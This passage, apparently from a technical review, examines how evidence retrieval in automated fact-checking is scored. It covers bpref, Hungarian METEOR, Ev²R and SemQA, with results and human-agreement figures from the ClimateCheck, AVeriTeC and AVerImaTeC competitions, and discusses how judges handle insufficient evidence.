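Researchers can also change how they treat unjudged passages. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three options: counting them as irrelevant, deleting them from the ranking, or reporting a range of possible scores. Suppose a system returns J, A, D, E and B, where J is the unmarked sentence about the five-year-old tunnel. Annotators have judged A and B relevant and D irrelevant, and nobody has judged J or E. Precision is 2/5 if J and E count as irrelevant and 2/3 if they are deleted, and the range of possible scores is 2/5 to 4/5.

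Binary preference, or bpref, uses only judged passages and measures how often relevant ones rank above irrelevant ones. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, defined it as

bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (1 − *n*ᵣ/*R*),

where *R* is the number of passages judged relevant. The sum covers each relevant passage *r* that the system returned, and *n*ᵣ is the number of judged irrelevant passages ranked above it, up to a maximum of *R*. In the example, *R* is 2. Passage A has no judged irrelevant passage above it and contributes 1. Passage B has D above it and contributes 1 − 1/2. The sum is 1.5, so bpref is 0.75, and deleting J and E from the list would not change it.

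Buckley and Voorhees tested the measure by randomly removing judgments from TREC collections. The ranking of systems by bpref changed less than their ranking by standard measures. Three conditions of that test often fail in fact-checking:

- The remaining judgments were a fair sample. Pooled judgments can favour the systems that built the pool. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, obtained more accurate evaluations than bpref by automatically generating judgments to correct for this bias.
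- The original collections had dozens of relevant documents per query. Buckley and Voorhees warn that bpref is too coarse when there are only one or two, and for that reason they used a modified version in their tests. With two relevant passages, as in the example, bpref can take only five values.
- The systems returned up to 1,000 documents per query. In a list of five, every unjudged passage takes a place that a judged relevant one could have filled. Bpref does not penalise the unjudged passage directly, but it gives no credit for it either, and a list containing only J would score zero.

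### What ClimateCheck 2026 changed

The 2026 ClimateCheck competition shows how much these problems can matter. Systems returned five abstracts per claim, and the official retrieval score was the average of Recall@5 and bpref. Only abstracts that supported or refuted the claim counted as evidence. The test set has 1,015 pairs of claims with evidence abstracts for 163 claims, about six per claim, so even a perfect list of five would often fall short of full recall.

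Abu Ahmad and colleagues then scored the abstracts that no annotator had judged, using a version of Ev²R, a method for comparing the content of retrieved evidence with a reference. A language model split each unjudged abstract and the claim's annotated abstracts into separate facts and measured how well they matched, to find the closest annotated abstract. A trained classifier then estimated the probability that the unjudged abstract should have the same label as that closest match. The abstract's score was the average of the match score and this probability, and each claim received the score of its best unjudged abstract.

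| System | Recall@5 | Bpref | Official retrieval score | Unjudged abstracts per claim | Ev²R score of unjudged abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateSense | 0.443 | 0.489 | 0.466 | 1.77 | 0.559 |
| berkbubus | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.441 | 1.67 | 0.554 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.403 | 0.459 | 0.431 | 1.92 | 0.606 |
| DFKI-IML | 0.352 | 0.401 | 0.377 | 1.97 | 0.568 |
| gardlz | 0.364 | 0.314 | 0.340 | 2.16 | 0.585 |
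| ytsoneva | 0.094 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 4.06 | 0.672 |

The last-placed team, ytsoneva, had the highest Ev²R score, and the two leading teams had the lowest. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the official measures penalised ytsoneva almost entirely for returning abstracts that nobody had judged, and that these abstracts were reasonably good. Bpref did not prevent this penalty, because usually four of the team's five abstracts were unjudged.

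The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Only the best score for each claim counts, so a system with four unjudged abstracts has about twice as many chances of a high score as a system with two. Apart from the baseline, the Ev²R scores follow the number of unjudged abstracts almost exactly. The systems were also scored on different sets of claims, because only claims with unjudged abstracts were included. There were 163 for ytsoneva and between 106 and 135 for the others. The Ev²R scores also exclude the annotated abstracts that a system found, so they reflect only the leading teams' remaining abstracts.

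The organisers did not change the official ranking. Their results give good reason to doubt that ytsoneva's search was as poor as its score of 0.105 would imply, but they do not show that it was the best. Having annotators read a random sample of each team's unjudged abstracts would test this more directly.

### Indirect evidence in real fact-checking

Incomplete annotation is especially likely when evidence bears on a claim indirectly. Checking a claim about a vaccine's safety may require documents about its production, clinical trials and regulatory approval, none of which has to repeat the claim. *FactIR* (V and Setty, 2025) is a test of searches for such evidence, built from the records of Factiverse, a company whose software fact-checkers use. It contains 90,047 documents and 100 claims that users entered between 2021 and 2023. Professional fact-checkers and people with journalism backgrounds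 judged whether the evidence the software showed them could help verify a claim. For the claim that a keto diet can cure cancer, an article on the diet's general benefits is irrelevant, while a study of the diet as a cancer treatment is relevant even if it disproves the claim.

| Search method | Recall@5 | Recall@100 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.253 | 0.779 | 0.288 |
| BM25 with the best reranker | 0.277 | 0.779 | 0.308 |
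| Best embedding model | 0.302 | 0.795 | 0.367 |

BM25 put most of the relevant documents in its first 100 results but only a quarter in its first five. Reranking closed little of this gap. Only two of the seven rerankers that V and Setty tested raised Recall@5, and four lowered it. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a claim with ten relevant documents can have a Recall@5 of at most 0.5. nDCG@5 accounts for this limit by comparing each list with the best possible list of five, and it was still low.

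These figures depend on 1,413 judgments out of about nine million possible pairs of claim and document. Two researchers reviewed the judgments and considered 88% of them correct. Documents that the software never showed to a fact-checker have no judgment, so a new search method earns no credit for finding them. Each judgment also concerns only one document, so the judgments do not record which documents together would settle a claim. A system could return every relevant document about the vaccine's production and approval, score well on recall, and still have no trial results for judging its safety.

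## Scoring open-web evidence by comparing its content with a reference

FEVER's scoring program can match passages because every system searches the same copy of Wikipedia, in which each sentence has a page title and a number. The open web has no such index. If an annotator takes the Callow Tunnel's opening date from a council website and a system finds it in a newspaper, the two passages have different addresses and wording, so a program that matches passages would mark the newspaper wrong.

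Different facts can also settle the same claim. Two AVeriTeC annotators separately checked a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa. One recorded that the country ranked ninth out of 53 African countries, and the other that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Schlichtkrull and colleagues accept that both may be valid ways to compare South Africa with other countries. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Dr Fauci had issued a press statement advising against wearing masks outdoors. Evidence could refute it by showing that the speaker was someone else or that the content of the statement was wrong.

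Open-web scoring therefore compares the content of evidence, rather than its source, with a reference. Annotators write this reference, so valid evidence that they did not record remains a problem, as it is in fixed collections.

### Hungarian METEOR

Most systems submit their AVeriTeC evidence as questions and answers, like the reference. The dataset's original measure, Hungarian METEOR, compares the submitted evidence with the reference in three steps.

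The first step uses METEOR to score the similarity of every submitted pair to every reference pair. METEOR is a machine translation measure that scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the words they share. It also counts matching word stems and synonyms, and lowers the score if the shared words come in a different order.

For the bridge claim, suppose the annotators recorded "When did the Dunmere Bridge open? In 1934" and "When did the Callow Tunnel open? In 1929". A system submits three pairs, with these invented similarity scores:

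| Submitted pair | Reference: bridge | Reference: tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| P. "What year did the Dunmere Bridge open? May 1934." | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Q. "When could cars first use the Callow crossing? In 1929." | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| R. "Does the Callow Tunnel charge a toll? No." | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The second step assigns submitted pairs to reference pairs, using each pair at most once, to maximize their total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems, finds the best solution. Here it matches P with the bridge and Q with the tunnel, for a total of 0.85, compared with 0.70 if they were swapped.

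The third step divides the total by the number of reference pairs, so the score is 0.85/2, or 0.425. In general,

*u* = (1/*n*) × max Σ *f*(*s*, *r*),

where *n* is the number of reference pairs, *f* is METEOR, the sum covers the matched pairs of submitted text *s* and reference text *r*, and the maximum is over all one-to-one assignments. If *f* were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, *u* would be ordinary recall.

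Pair R stays unmatched, which does not lower the system's score. Schlichtkrull and colleagues left out precision to avoid penalising useful extra questions, but they score only the first ten pairs.

The measure can also give worse evidence a higher score. In the matrix, P has a similarity of 0.40 to the tunnel's reference pair because both questions are about when something opened, although P doesn't mention the tunnel. If the system submitted P twice and dropped Q, the two copies would match both reference pairs and the score would rise to 0.50, even though the evidence would no longer include the tunnel's date.

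Several teams in the 2024 competition noticed that duplicates could raise a system's evidence score. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues added two extra copies of each question to their baseline system's output, its score rose by 2 points. Submitting too few pairs lowers the score, because every unmatched reference pair counts as zero.

### The AVeriTeC score

The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which the verdict is right and the evidence score reaches a threshold. In 2024, the evidence score was Hungarian METEOR and the threshold was 0.25. With the invented figures above, P alone would score 0.60/2 = 0.30 and reach the threshold with only one of the two dates.

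Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose 0.25 after comparing the evidence that pairs of annotators had independently collected for the same 100 claims. One annotator's evidence scored 0.22 on average against the other's, so a typical human fact-checker would fall below the threshold. In many low-scoring cases, the annotators had used different sources to reach the same verdict or had phrased equivalent questions differently.

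The best systems in 2024 scored about 0.35, well above the human figure. However, they could submit ten pairs per claim, whereas annotators wrote fewer than three on average, and the store that most teams searched always included the pages the annotators had used. The higher scores therefore do not show that the systems found better evidence than people do.

Results also depend heavily on the threshold. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT that wrote its own questions and answers without searching. It scored 17% with a threshold of 0.20, 10% with 0.25 and 6% with 0.30.

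ChatGPT had no real sources, so those percentages should all be zero if the aim is to reward evidence from real sources. For a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it gave the right verdict but supported it with a statement it falsely attributed to the US Department of Agriculture. Hungarian METEOR compares a system's text with the reference but does not check whether the cited page contains that text.

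The organisers of the 2024 competition separately checked whether the cited pages supported the teams' answers. They read 20 answers from each of the four leading teams, chosen from those that an automatic classifier could not confirm. The pages supported all 20 answers from the winning team, TUDA_MAI, 19 from HUMANE, 17 from AIC CTU and 12 from Dunamu-ml. Most of the errors came from taking a passage out of context or otherwise misreading it.

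### What human raters thought of the 2024 evidence

To test the measure, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked the competing teams to rate one another's evidence. Thirteen teams each rated 30 samples, including five with known answers to check the raters. After the organisers removed those five and any evidence that was empty, unintelligible or irrelevant, 278 ratings remained.

Raters scored each sample from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including coverage, which is how much of the reference evidence the system's evidence includes, and relevance, which is how much the system's evidence helps in checking the claim. The organisers compared these ratings with Hungarian METEOR using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the samples in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

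Hungarian METEOR's correlation with human judgments was 0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance, and the highest for any quality was 0.117, for lack of repetition. The metric therefore gave almost no information about which samples people thought were better, even on coverage, which it is supposed to measure.

Three examples show why:

- One claim was that Great Britain's new Highway Code tells drivers to leave five feet when overtaking cyclists. A system submitted two questions on the subject and answered both with "No answer could be found". The evidence scored highly because the questions resembled the reference.
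- Another claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. A system's answers repeated those figures, while the reference gave £21,588 and £23,720. The evidence again scored highly, because only the numbers differed.
- A third claim was that foreign correspondents in China work in an open and free environment. The system cited a survey in which nearly half of correspondents reported interference, harassment or violence. The reference described daily censorship instructions to the media. A human rater gave the system's evidence full marks on every quality, but its automatic score was low.

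The human ratings also contain errors. For example, the person rating the evidence for the claim about teachers' salaries gave it 5 out of 5 for coverage, despite the conflicting figures.

Ratings for coverage and relevance often differed widely. Raters gave 71% of the samples a 4 or 5 for relevance, but gave 36% a 1 or 2 for coverage. Much of the evidence was useful but different from what the annotators had recorded. Any score based on similarity to the reference will undervalue such evidence, even if it measures similarity well.

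A measure can fail on individual claims and still rank systems correctly if its errors average out. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that the order of the teams was similar in the human ratings, with only minor shifts. Some of the averages they give do not fit this description:

| Team | Place in 2024 | Hungarian METEOR | AVeriTeC score | Average human rating for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
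| TUDA_MAI | 1 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| HUMANE | 2 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| AIC CTU | 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| Dunamu-ml | 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Papelo | 5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| Factors | Last | 0.14 | 0.05 | 3.3 |

HUMANE came second in the competition but had one of the lower coverage ratings, while the last-placed team had the sixth-highest of 21. These averages are based on about 13 samples per team, so they are too rough to confirm or overturn the official ranking.

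### How Ev²R works

Akhtar and colleagues designed Ev²R to compare meaning instead of wording and to give some credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. They first released it in 2024, and a journal published it in 2026. It has two components.

The first component compares the retrieved evidence with the reference. A language model splits both into atomic facts, which in practice are separate sentences, and checks whether each fact is supported by the other text. The model is prompted to use only the texts provided. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference supports, recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

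The second component uses the reference verdict but not the reference evidence. A small classifier called DeBERTa takes the claim and the retrieved evidence and gives each possible verdict a probability. The score is the probability of the correct verdict, *s*. Akhtar and colleagues trained the classifier on general reasoning datasets and then on fact-checking datasets, including FEVER, HoVer and AVeriTeC.

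The final score gives both components equal weight:

Ev²R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × *s*

Suppose the reference for the bridge claim contains two facts, that the bridge opened in 1934 and that the tunnel opened in 1929. The table shows scores for three possible sets of retrieved evidence, using invented values for *s*.

| Retrieved evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Probability of "refuted" | Ev²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
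| Both dates and the museum's opening in 2003 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The bridge's date only | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| "The Callow Tunnel was five years old when the Dunmere Bridge opened." | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The sentence about the five-year-old tunnel gives neither date, so its F1 is zero, but the verdict component raises its Ev²R score to 0.48. That is only slightly higher than the score for the bridge's date alone, even though that date cannot show whether the claim is true.

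In real cases, each component has failed when used without the other. One claim was that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. A system found that it was sixth, while the reference ranked it seventh. Both rankings refute the claim, but the first component treats them as a mismatch.

Another claim was that Scotland spends more on health per head than the rest of the UK. The retrieved evidence supported the claim with figures for 2013/14 that put Scotland ahead of England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The reference figures put Northern Ireland ahead of Scotland, so the verdict component gave the retrieved evidence a low score. Separate precision and recall scores can help a reader see where the two sets of evidence agree and differ.

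### How well Ev²R agrees with people

Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev²R on the same 278 samples from the 2024 competition. Besides coverage and relevance, they used verdict agreement. For this measure, a rater read the retrieved evidence and chose a verdict, which counted as agreement if it matched the reference. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human judgements.

| Automatic score | Verdict agreement | Coverage | Relevance |
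|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | −0.029 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| METEOR without one-to-one matching | 0.152 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o, with the claim but no reference | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.292 |
| Ev²R, reference component with GPT-4o (F1) | 0.295 | 0.306 | 0.295 |
| Ev²R, verdict component | 0.487 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| Ev²R, both components | 0.500 | 0.321 | 0.297 |

Ev²R scores agree with human judgments far better than Hungarian METEOR scores do. The second row suggests that word matching is only part of Hungarian METEOR's problem, because METEOR's correlation with coverage was 0.229 without the one-to-one assignment and almost zero with it. For example, the assignment cannot handle one long answer that covers several reference answers.

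The reference component contributed little to the figure of 0.500. The verdict component alone reached 0.487 (Akhtar and colleagues also give this figure as 0.475), and with 278 samples, a difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. On coverage and relevance, the combination did slightly worse than the verdict component alone.

The test of verdict agreement also favours the verdict component, because the raters decided whether the evidence leads to the correct verdict and the component estimates almost exactly that. Coverage is a more independent test, and the verdict component still did better on it than the F1 computed with GPT-4o.

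There are still reasons to combine the verdict and reference components. Recall can show which fact is missing, while the verdict component gives only a single probability. Akhtar and colleagues also cite research in which similar classifiers reached correct answers through superficial features such as shared words. This classifier learned partly from FEVER, where the wording of a claim is often enough to predict its label. It might therefore assign a high probability to the right verdict even when the evidence is unrelated to the claim. The reference component would detect such cases, but human ratings of ordinary system output do not show how often they occur.

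The choice of language model affects Ev²R more than Akhtar and colleagues suggest when they describe its effect on overall performance as limited. When other models replaced GPT-4o, the correlation with verdict agreement was 0.472 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.324 for Llama 3.1 and 0.129 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Flash correlation was much lower than the one obtained with no reference component, yet the Flash version had the highest correlation with relevance, at 0.403. Laboratories that compute Ev²R scores with different language models may therefore be using measures that behave quite differently.

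Results also vary between datasets. On FEVER at least, checking evidence against the claim was more informative than comparing it with a reference. Akhtar and colleagues paired different evidence sets for the same claim and tested whether each score could identify pairs that led to the same verdict. Ev²R with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.366. GPT-4o without a reference reached 0.457 by splitting the claim into facts and counting how many the evidence supported or refuted.

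### What happens when the evidence changes

Akhtar and colleagues also altered evidence automatically and measured how the scores changed. A good score should fall when the alteration destroys information and stay the same when it preserves the meaning. The table gives the percentage change in METEOR and in the reference component of Ev²R, with GPT-4o as the language model.

| Change to the evidence | The score should | METEOR | Ev²R precision | Ev²R recall |
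|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a substantial part | Fall | −30.6 | −21.2 | −59.5 |
| Put all the words in random order | Fall | −32.3 | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Repeat sentences | Stay the same | −26.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Write numbers as words | Stay the same | −8.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Replace words with synonyms | Stay the same | −8.2 | −11.6 | −11.3 |
| Add a sentence from another claim's evidence | Stay the same | −31.8 | −28.7 | −2.2 |

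Ev²R recall responded well to most of these changes. It fell by more than half when necessary evidence was removed and barely changed when sentences were repeated or irrelevant text was added. Precision dropped when an unrelated sentence was added, which is arguably correct because precision is meant to measure how much of the evidence the reference supports.

The exception is random word order, which made the text impossible for a person to understand but lowered precision and recall by only 6% to 7%. Akhtar and colleagues count small changes in both kinds of test as robustness, but here a small change is a fault, because a reader could not use the evidence. GPT-4o probably reconstructed the facts from the jumbled words. Systems rarely submit jumbled evidence, so the result matters less for competitions than it would for judging whether evidence is readable.

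The results for the verdict component are harder to interpret because the study's table and text are inconsistent about which of two sets of DeBERTa classifier figures belongs to Ev²R. The average loss after harmless changes is 3.8% in one set and 39.8% in the other.

### The 2025 competition

The second AVeriTeC competition replaced Hungarian METEOR with the recall part of Ev²R, leaving out precision and the verdict component (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). A verdict earned credit only if recall was above 0.5. The organisers chose that threshold to give high agreement between annotators on the 100 claims that two people had checked.

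The threshold's effect depends on the number of facts in the reference. With two facts, a recall of exactly 0.5 is not enough, so a system must find both dates for the bridge claim. With three facts, finding two is enough, even if the missing one is essential to the verdict.

The competition used 1,000 new claims. Systems had to run on a single graphics processor with open-weight models and take no more than a minute per claim on average.

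| System | Recall, questions only | Recall, questions and answers | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.200 | 0.477 | 33.2% |
| HUMANE | 0.193 | 0.430 | 27.1% |
| Yellow Flash | 0.156 | 0.410 | 25.3% |
| FZIGOT | 0.362 | 0.400 | 24.4% |
| EFC | 0.125 | 0.352 | 20.5% |
| Checkmate | 0.185 | 0.337 | 20.4% |
| Baseline | 0.272 | 0.336 | 20.2% |
| OldJoe | 0.182 | 0.388 | 15.2% |

The winner's 33.2% is not comparable with the 2024 winner's 63%, because the claims, the permitted models and the evidence score had all changed.

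Reporting an evidence score alongside the AVeriTeC score helps to locate some of the systems' problems. OldJoe recovered more of the reference evidence than the baseline and two of the teams above it, so wrong verdicts probably explain its last place. The question score, which measures how closely a system's questions resemble the annotators', is less useful. When the organisers replaced the winning system's language model with GPT-4o, its question score rose from 0.200 to 0.504, but its evidence recall fell from 0.477 to 0.437 and its AVeriTeC score from 33.2% to 26.9%.

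The new measure appears stricter about numbers. In 2024, the average AVeriTeC score was 0.29 for both numerical claims and claims about events or properties. In 2025, it was 0.16 for numerical claims and 0.30 for the others. The organisers think the change of measure probably contributed to this gap. Hungarian METEOR could give a high score to an answer with the right wording but the wrong number, such as a salary, whereas a model that checks facts should reject it. The 2025 claims were also new, which may explain some of the gap.

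The automatic score also agreed better with human ratings. Raters from six of the teams and two volunteers provided 198 usable ratings of system evidence. The automatic score's correlation with these ratings was 0.404 for coverage and 0.244 for relevance, compared with almost zero for both in 2024. The teams' ranking by average coverage rating was close to the official ranking, with AIC CTU clearly first.

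The higher correlation with coverage shows that the score now measures resemblance to the reference better, but not that it treats alternative evidence fairly. The organisers justified the change partly with the example of South Africa's alcohol consumption, where either the ranking or the number of litres might be valid evidence. But if the reference contains only the ranking, evidence giving the litres still has a recall of zero. Ev²R's verdict component could have given that evidence some credit, but the competition left that component out.

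Low coverage can mean poor evidence, but as Akhtar and colleagues note, it can also mean that a system used different facts or sources. Such differences probably affect many claims. Raters gave 79% of the samples a 4 or 5 for relevance, but gave 41% a 1 or 2 for coverage. The gap between relevance and coverage was wider than in 2024.

### SemQA, a cheaper alternative

Ev²R needs a large language model to compare two sets of evidence for every claim, which is slow and expensive for a team scoring many versions of its system. *SemQA* (Indrehus, Vannebo and Pop, 2025) proposes a lighter method for evidence written as questions and answers.

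SemQA compares questions by their embeddings. It compares answers by running a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, in both directions. For example, "The bridge opened in May 1934" implies "The bridge opened in 1934", but the second sentence does not imply the first. Checking both directions can therefore separate answers with the same meaning from answers where one is more detailed. It should also detect that the teachers' salaries differ, because neither £22,000 nor £23,720 implies the other.

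Indrehus and colleagues assessed SemQA with human ratings, correlations with existing measures and a review of individual examples. The method may use fewer resources to compare meanings, but it still depends on a reference. An answer giving litres per person neither implies nor follows from one giving a country's rank, so SemQA would not count them as alternative evidence for the same claim.

### Claims with images

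The 2026 competition extended the approach to claims that combine text and images, such as a photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 1,297 such claims, including 352 for the final test. Evidence could include images as well as text.

The scoring program first compares the text of the retrieved evidence with the reference, using the recall part of Ev²R. If the text matches and the reference includes an image, a model rates the similarity of the two images from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 cancels the match. The organisers used Gemma 3, an open-weight model, so others could reproduce the scores. They set the threshold at 0.3, so one fact out of three is enough.

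HUMANE won with an AVerImaTeC score of 54.6%, followed by ADA-AGGR with 53.7%. The baseline scored 11.4%. HUMANE also had the highest evidence recall, at 0.536.

Two teams independently rated each sample in the human evaluation, which makes it possible to compare the automatic score with a second person.

| Spearman correlation | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Between two human raters | 0.499 | 0.529 |
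| Between human raters and the automatic score | 0.310 | 0.319 |

People agree only moderately about the quality of evidence, so we shouldn't expect any automatic score to have a correlation near 1 with their ratings. This makes the 2025 correlation of 0.404 for coverage look better, although 2025 and 2026 used different claims and raters. In 2026, the automatic score still agreed with a human rater clearly less than another human did.

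When Cao and colleagues introduced the dataset, they reported closer agreement between the automatic scores and human judgments than the 2026 evaluation found. In their test, the scoring program compared two sets of evidence that annotators had written, while the 2026 evaluation used the output of real systems. In 2026, the scores matched human judgments somewhat better on evidence that the program scored highly. A test on carefully prepared human evidence can therefore make an automatic score look more reliable than it will be in a competition.

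The correlation with human coverage ratings also varied widely between teams. It was 0.575 for REVEAL but only 0.06 for HUMANE, the winner. Each team contributed evidence for only 25 claims, so the 95% intervals would be wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for REVEAL and −0.3 to 0.4 for HUMANE.

Cao and colleagues attribute HUMANE's low figure to its use of text alone. The reference sometimes included the claim's own image as evidence, and the scoring program counted a missing image as a gap. Human raters were instructed to do the same, but they often considered the image unnecessary because anyone checking the claim would already have it.

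The organisers suggest that such cases are ambiguous even for people, since human agreement on HUMANE's coverage was lower than average. But the difference is tiny (0.483 against 0.499), and on the other correlation measure they used, human agreement on HUMANE's evidence was higher than average. The raters largely agreed about which of HUMANE's evidence was good, but the automatic score did not match their judgements. A better language model would not necessarily fix this, because the program correctly compared the evidence with a reference that contained more than readers needed.

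## Scoring evidence by whether it suffices and how it moves the verdict

A reference-based score gives full credit only to facts that an annotator recorded. Yet anyone checking the bridge claim would accept the sentence "The Callow Tunnel was five years old when the Dunmere Bridge opened", because it settles the claim. Researchers have tried two ways of measuring how well evidence does this. Sufficiency ratings record whether a packet is enough to decide the claim, while utility scores measure how far it moves a particular judge towards the correct verdict.

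### Rating sufficiency

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of how much evidence fact-checking models treat as enough. The researchers took claims that three small language models had labelled correctly from the reference evidence, then used a program to remove a sentence or an optional phrase from that evidence. For example, one claim dated the discovery of uranium-235 to 2005, while the evidence gave 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the evidence cannot refute the claim.

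The same fact may appear twice, so removing text does not always create a gap. Three annotators therefore judged whether the remaining text was enough. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

When all three models agreed, their more common error was to keep a verdict without enough evidence. In 1,000 altered examples where all three kept their original verdict, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 where all three withdrew it, the annotators agreed that evidence was missing in 972. The researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of examples for each pattern of model agreement, so 43% is not the error rate to expect in ordinary use. The models detected 63% of the gaps left by a missing date but only 21% of those left by a missing adverbial phrase.

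Extra training on altered evidence raised the three models' combined macro-F1 for judging such evidence on HoVer from 65.9 to 79.1. Their score on the ordinary test rose only from 82.7 to 83.7, so that test alone would have shown little of the improvement.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for answering a question if it contains the information for a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Applied to fact-checking, the definition would count a packet of evidence as sufficient if it justifies either "supported" or "refuted".

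Raters can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, so they can also use it on new claims. But the answer in the text may be false. If one passage dates the bridge to 1934 and another wrongly dates the tunnel to 1940, the packet is sufficient but leads to the wrong verdict.

Researchers also have to decide how to judge a claim that the evidence doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks facts in encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs the judge never to answer "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't mention something. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) does nearly the opposite and counts a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. That rule makes some sense for claims of scientific consensus, since a real consensus should show up in the literature, but it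 could cause the bridge claim to be marked "refuted" just because the search failed.

### Why relevant evidence may not be enough

Evidence can be relevant to a claim without being enough to settle it. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) show how easily a test meant to measure sufficiency can measure relevance instead. Using SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, they counted how many of a question's words appeared in a passage. This count ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. It ranked them above unanswerable questions about the same passage only 57.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

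Scoring passages separately also fails when the evidence is split between them. Passage A gives the bridge's date and passage B gives the tunnel's, so neither refutes the claim alone. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested several ways of combining passage scores on questions that need more than one fact. A classifier first estimated whether each passage supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither. Averaging those estimates gave a macro-F1 of 0.652. Giving a second classifier information about the whole set, such as whether passages disagreed, raised it to 0.908. A model given all the passages together scored 0.889, so most of the benefit came from considering the passages as a set.

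*SURE-RAG* outperformed GPT-4o on these test packets, which the researchers had built themselves, but the result did not carry over to HaluBench, a dataset of answers that may lack support in their sources. On HaluBench, *SURE-RAG* scored an F1 of 0.334 at detecting unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.739.

### "Not enough information" as the hard case

The label "not enough information" means that a particular packet of evidence doesn't settle the claim. A true claim can correctly receive this label, and a better search can change which label is correct. To test whether judges recognise insufficient evidence, researchers have to construct packets that lack something needed for a verdict. If the gaps are too easy to spot, a weak judge can score well.

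Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained classifiers on SciFact claims with different kinds of insufficient evidence. When the training packets contained only a fixed marker meaning "no evidence", the classifier recognised that marker perfectly. But it had only learned to detect empty packets, so its F1 for "not enough information" was zero on related passages that did not settle the claim.

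Training the classifier on unrelated passages helped only a little. On 54 human-checked packets that were related but insufficient, it abstained on 21.6% and answered "supported" on 57.4%. Training on related passages that shared many words with the claim raised the abstention rate to 69.1%, and training on a mixture of all the constructions raised it to 91.5%.

Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, abstained on 96.3% of the same packets. But it abstained too often overall, on 45.3% of the full test set when only 34.5% was labeled that way. After training with the "no evidence" marker, it abstained on 1.1% of the difficult packets.

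Complete fact-checking systems also perform poorly on this label. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

Verdict accuracy can reward a judge for failing to abstain. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave judges only passages written for other claims, 27 of the smaller judge's 43 decisive verdicts matched the reference label, as did 17 of the larger judge's 21. An accuracy score would count those 44 verdicts as correct.

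### How reliable automatic raters are

Human sufficiency ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a model instead. *The RAT* (2026) uses a simple prompt that requests "Yes" if the documents are sufficient and "No" if they are not. Xu used a more detailed prompt that has the model split a claim into parts and mark each as supported, refuted, insufficient or mixed. For the bridge claim, this could show that only the tunnel's date is missing.

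Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition of sufficient context and one example. Its ratings matched human labels in 93.0% of 115 cases, compared with 80.9% for a program that checked whether the known answer appeared in the text.

Other raters make more errors, and one kind of error can be much more common than the other. The rater in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted 6.44% of insufficient texts but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. At those rates, a system that found sufficient evidence for 80 of 100 claims would score about 56. A comparison between two systems might still be fair, but the scores would greatly understate how often each one found enough evidence.

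Relying on the answering model to detect missing evidence is riskier. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that had insufficient evidence, and some also refused many questions that they could have answered.

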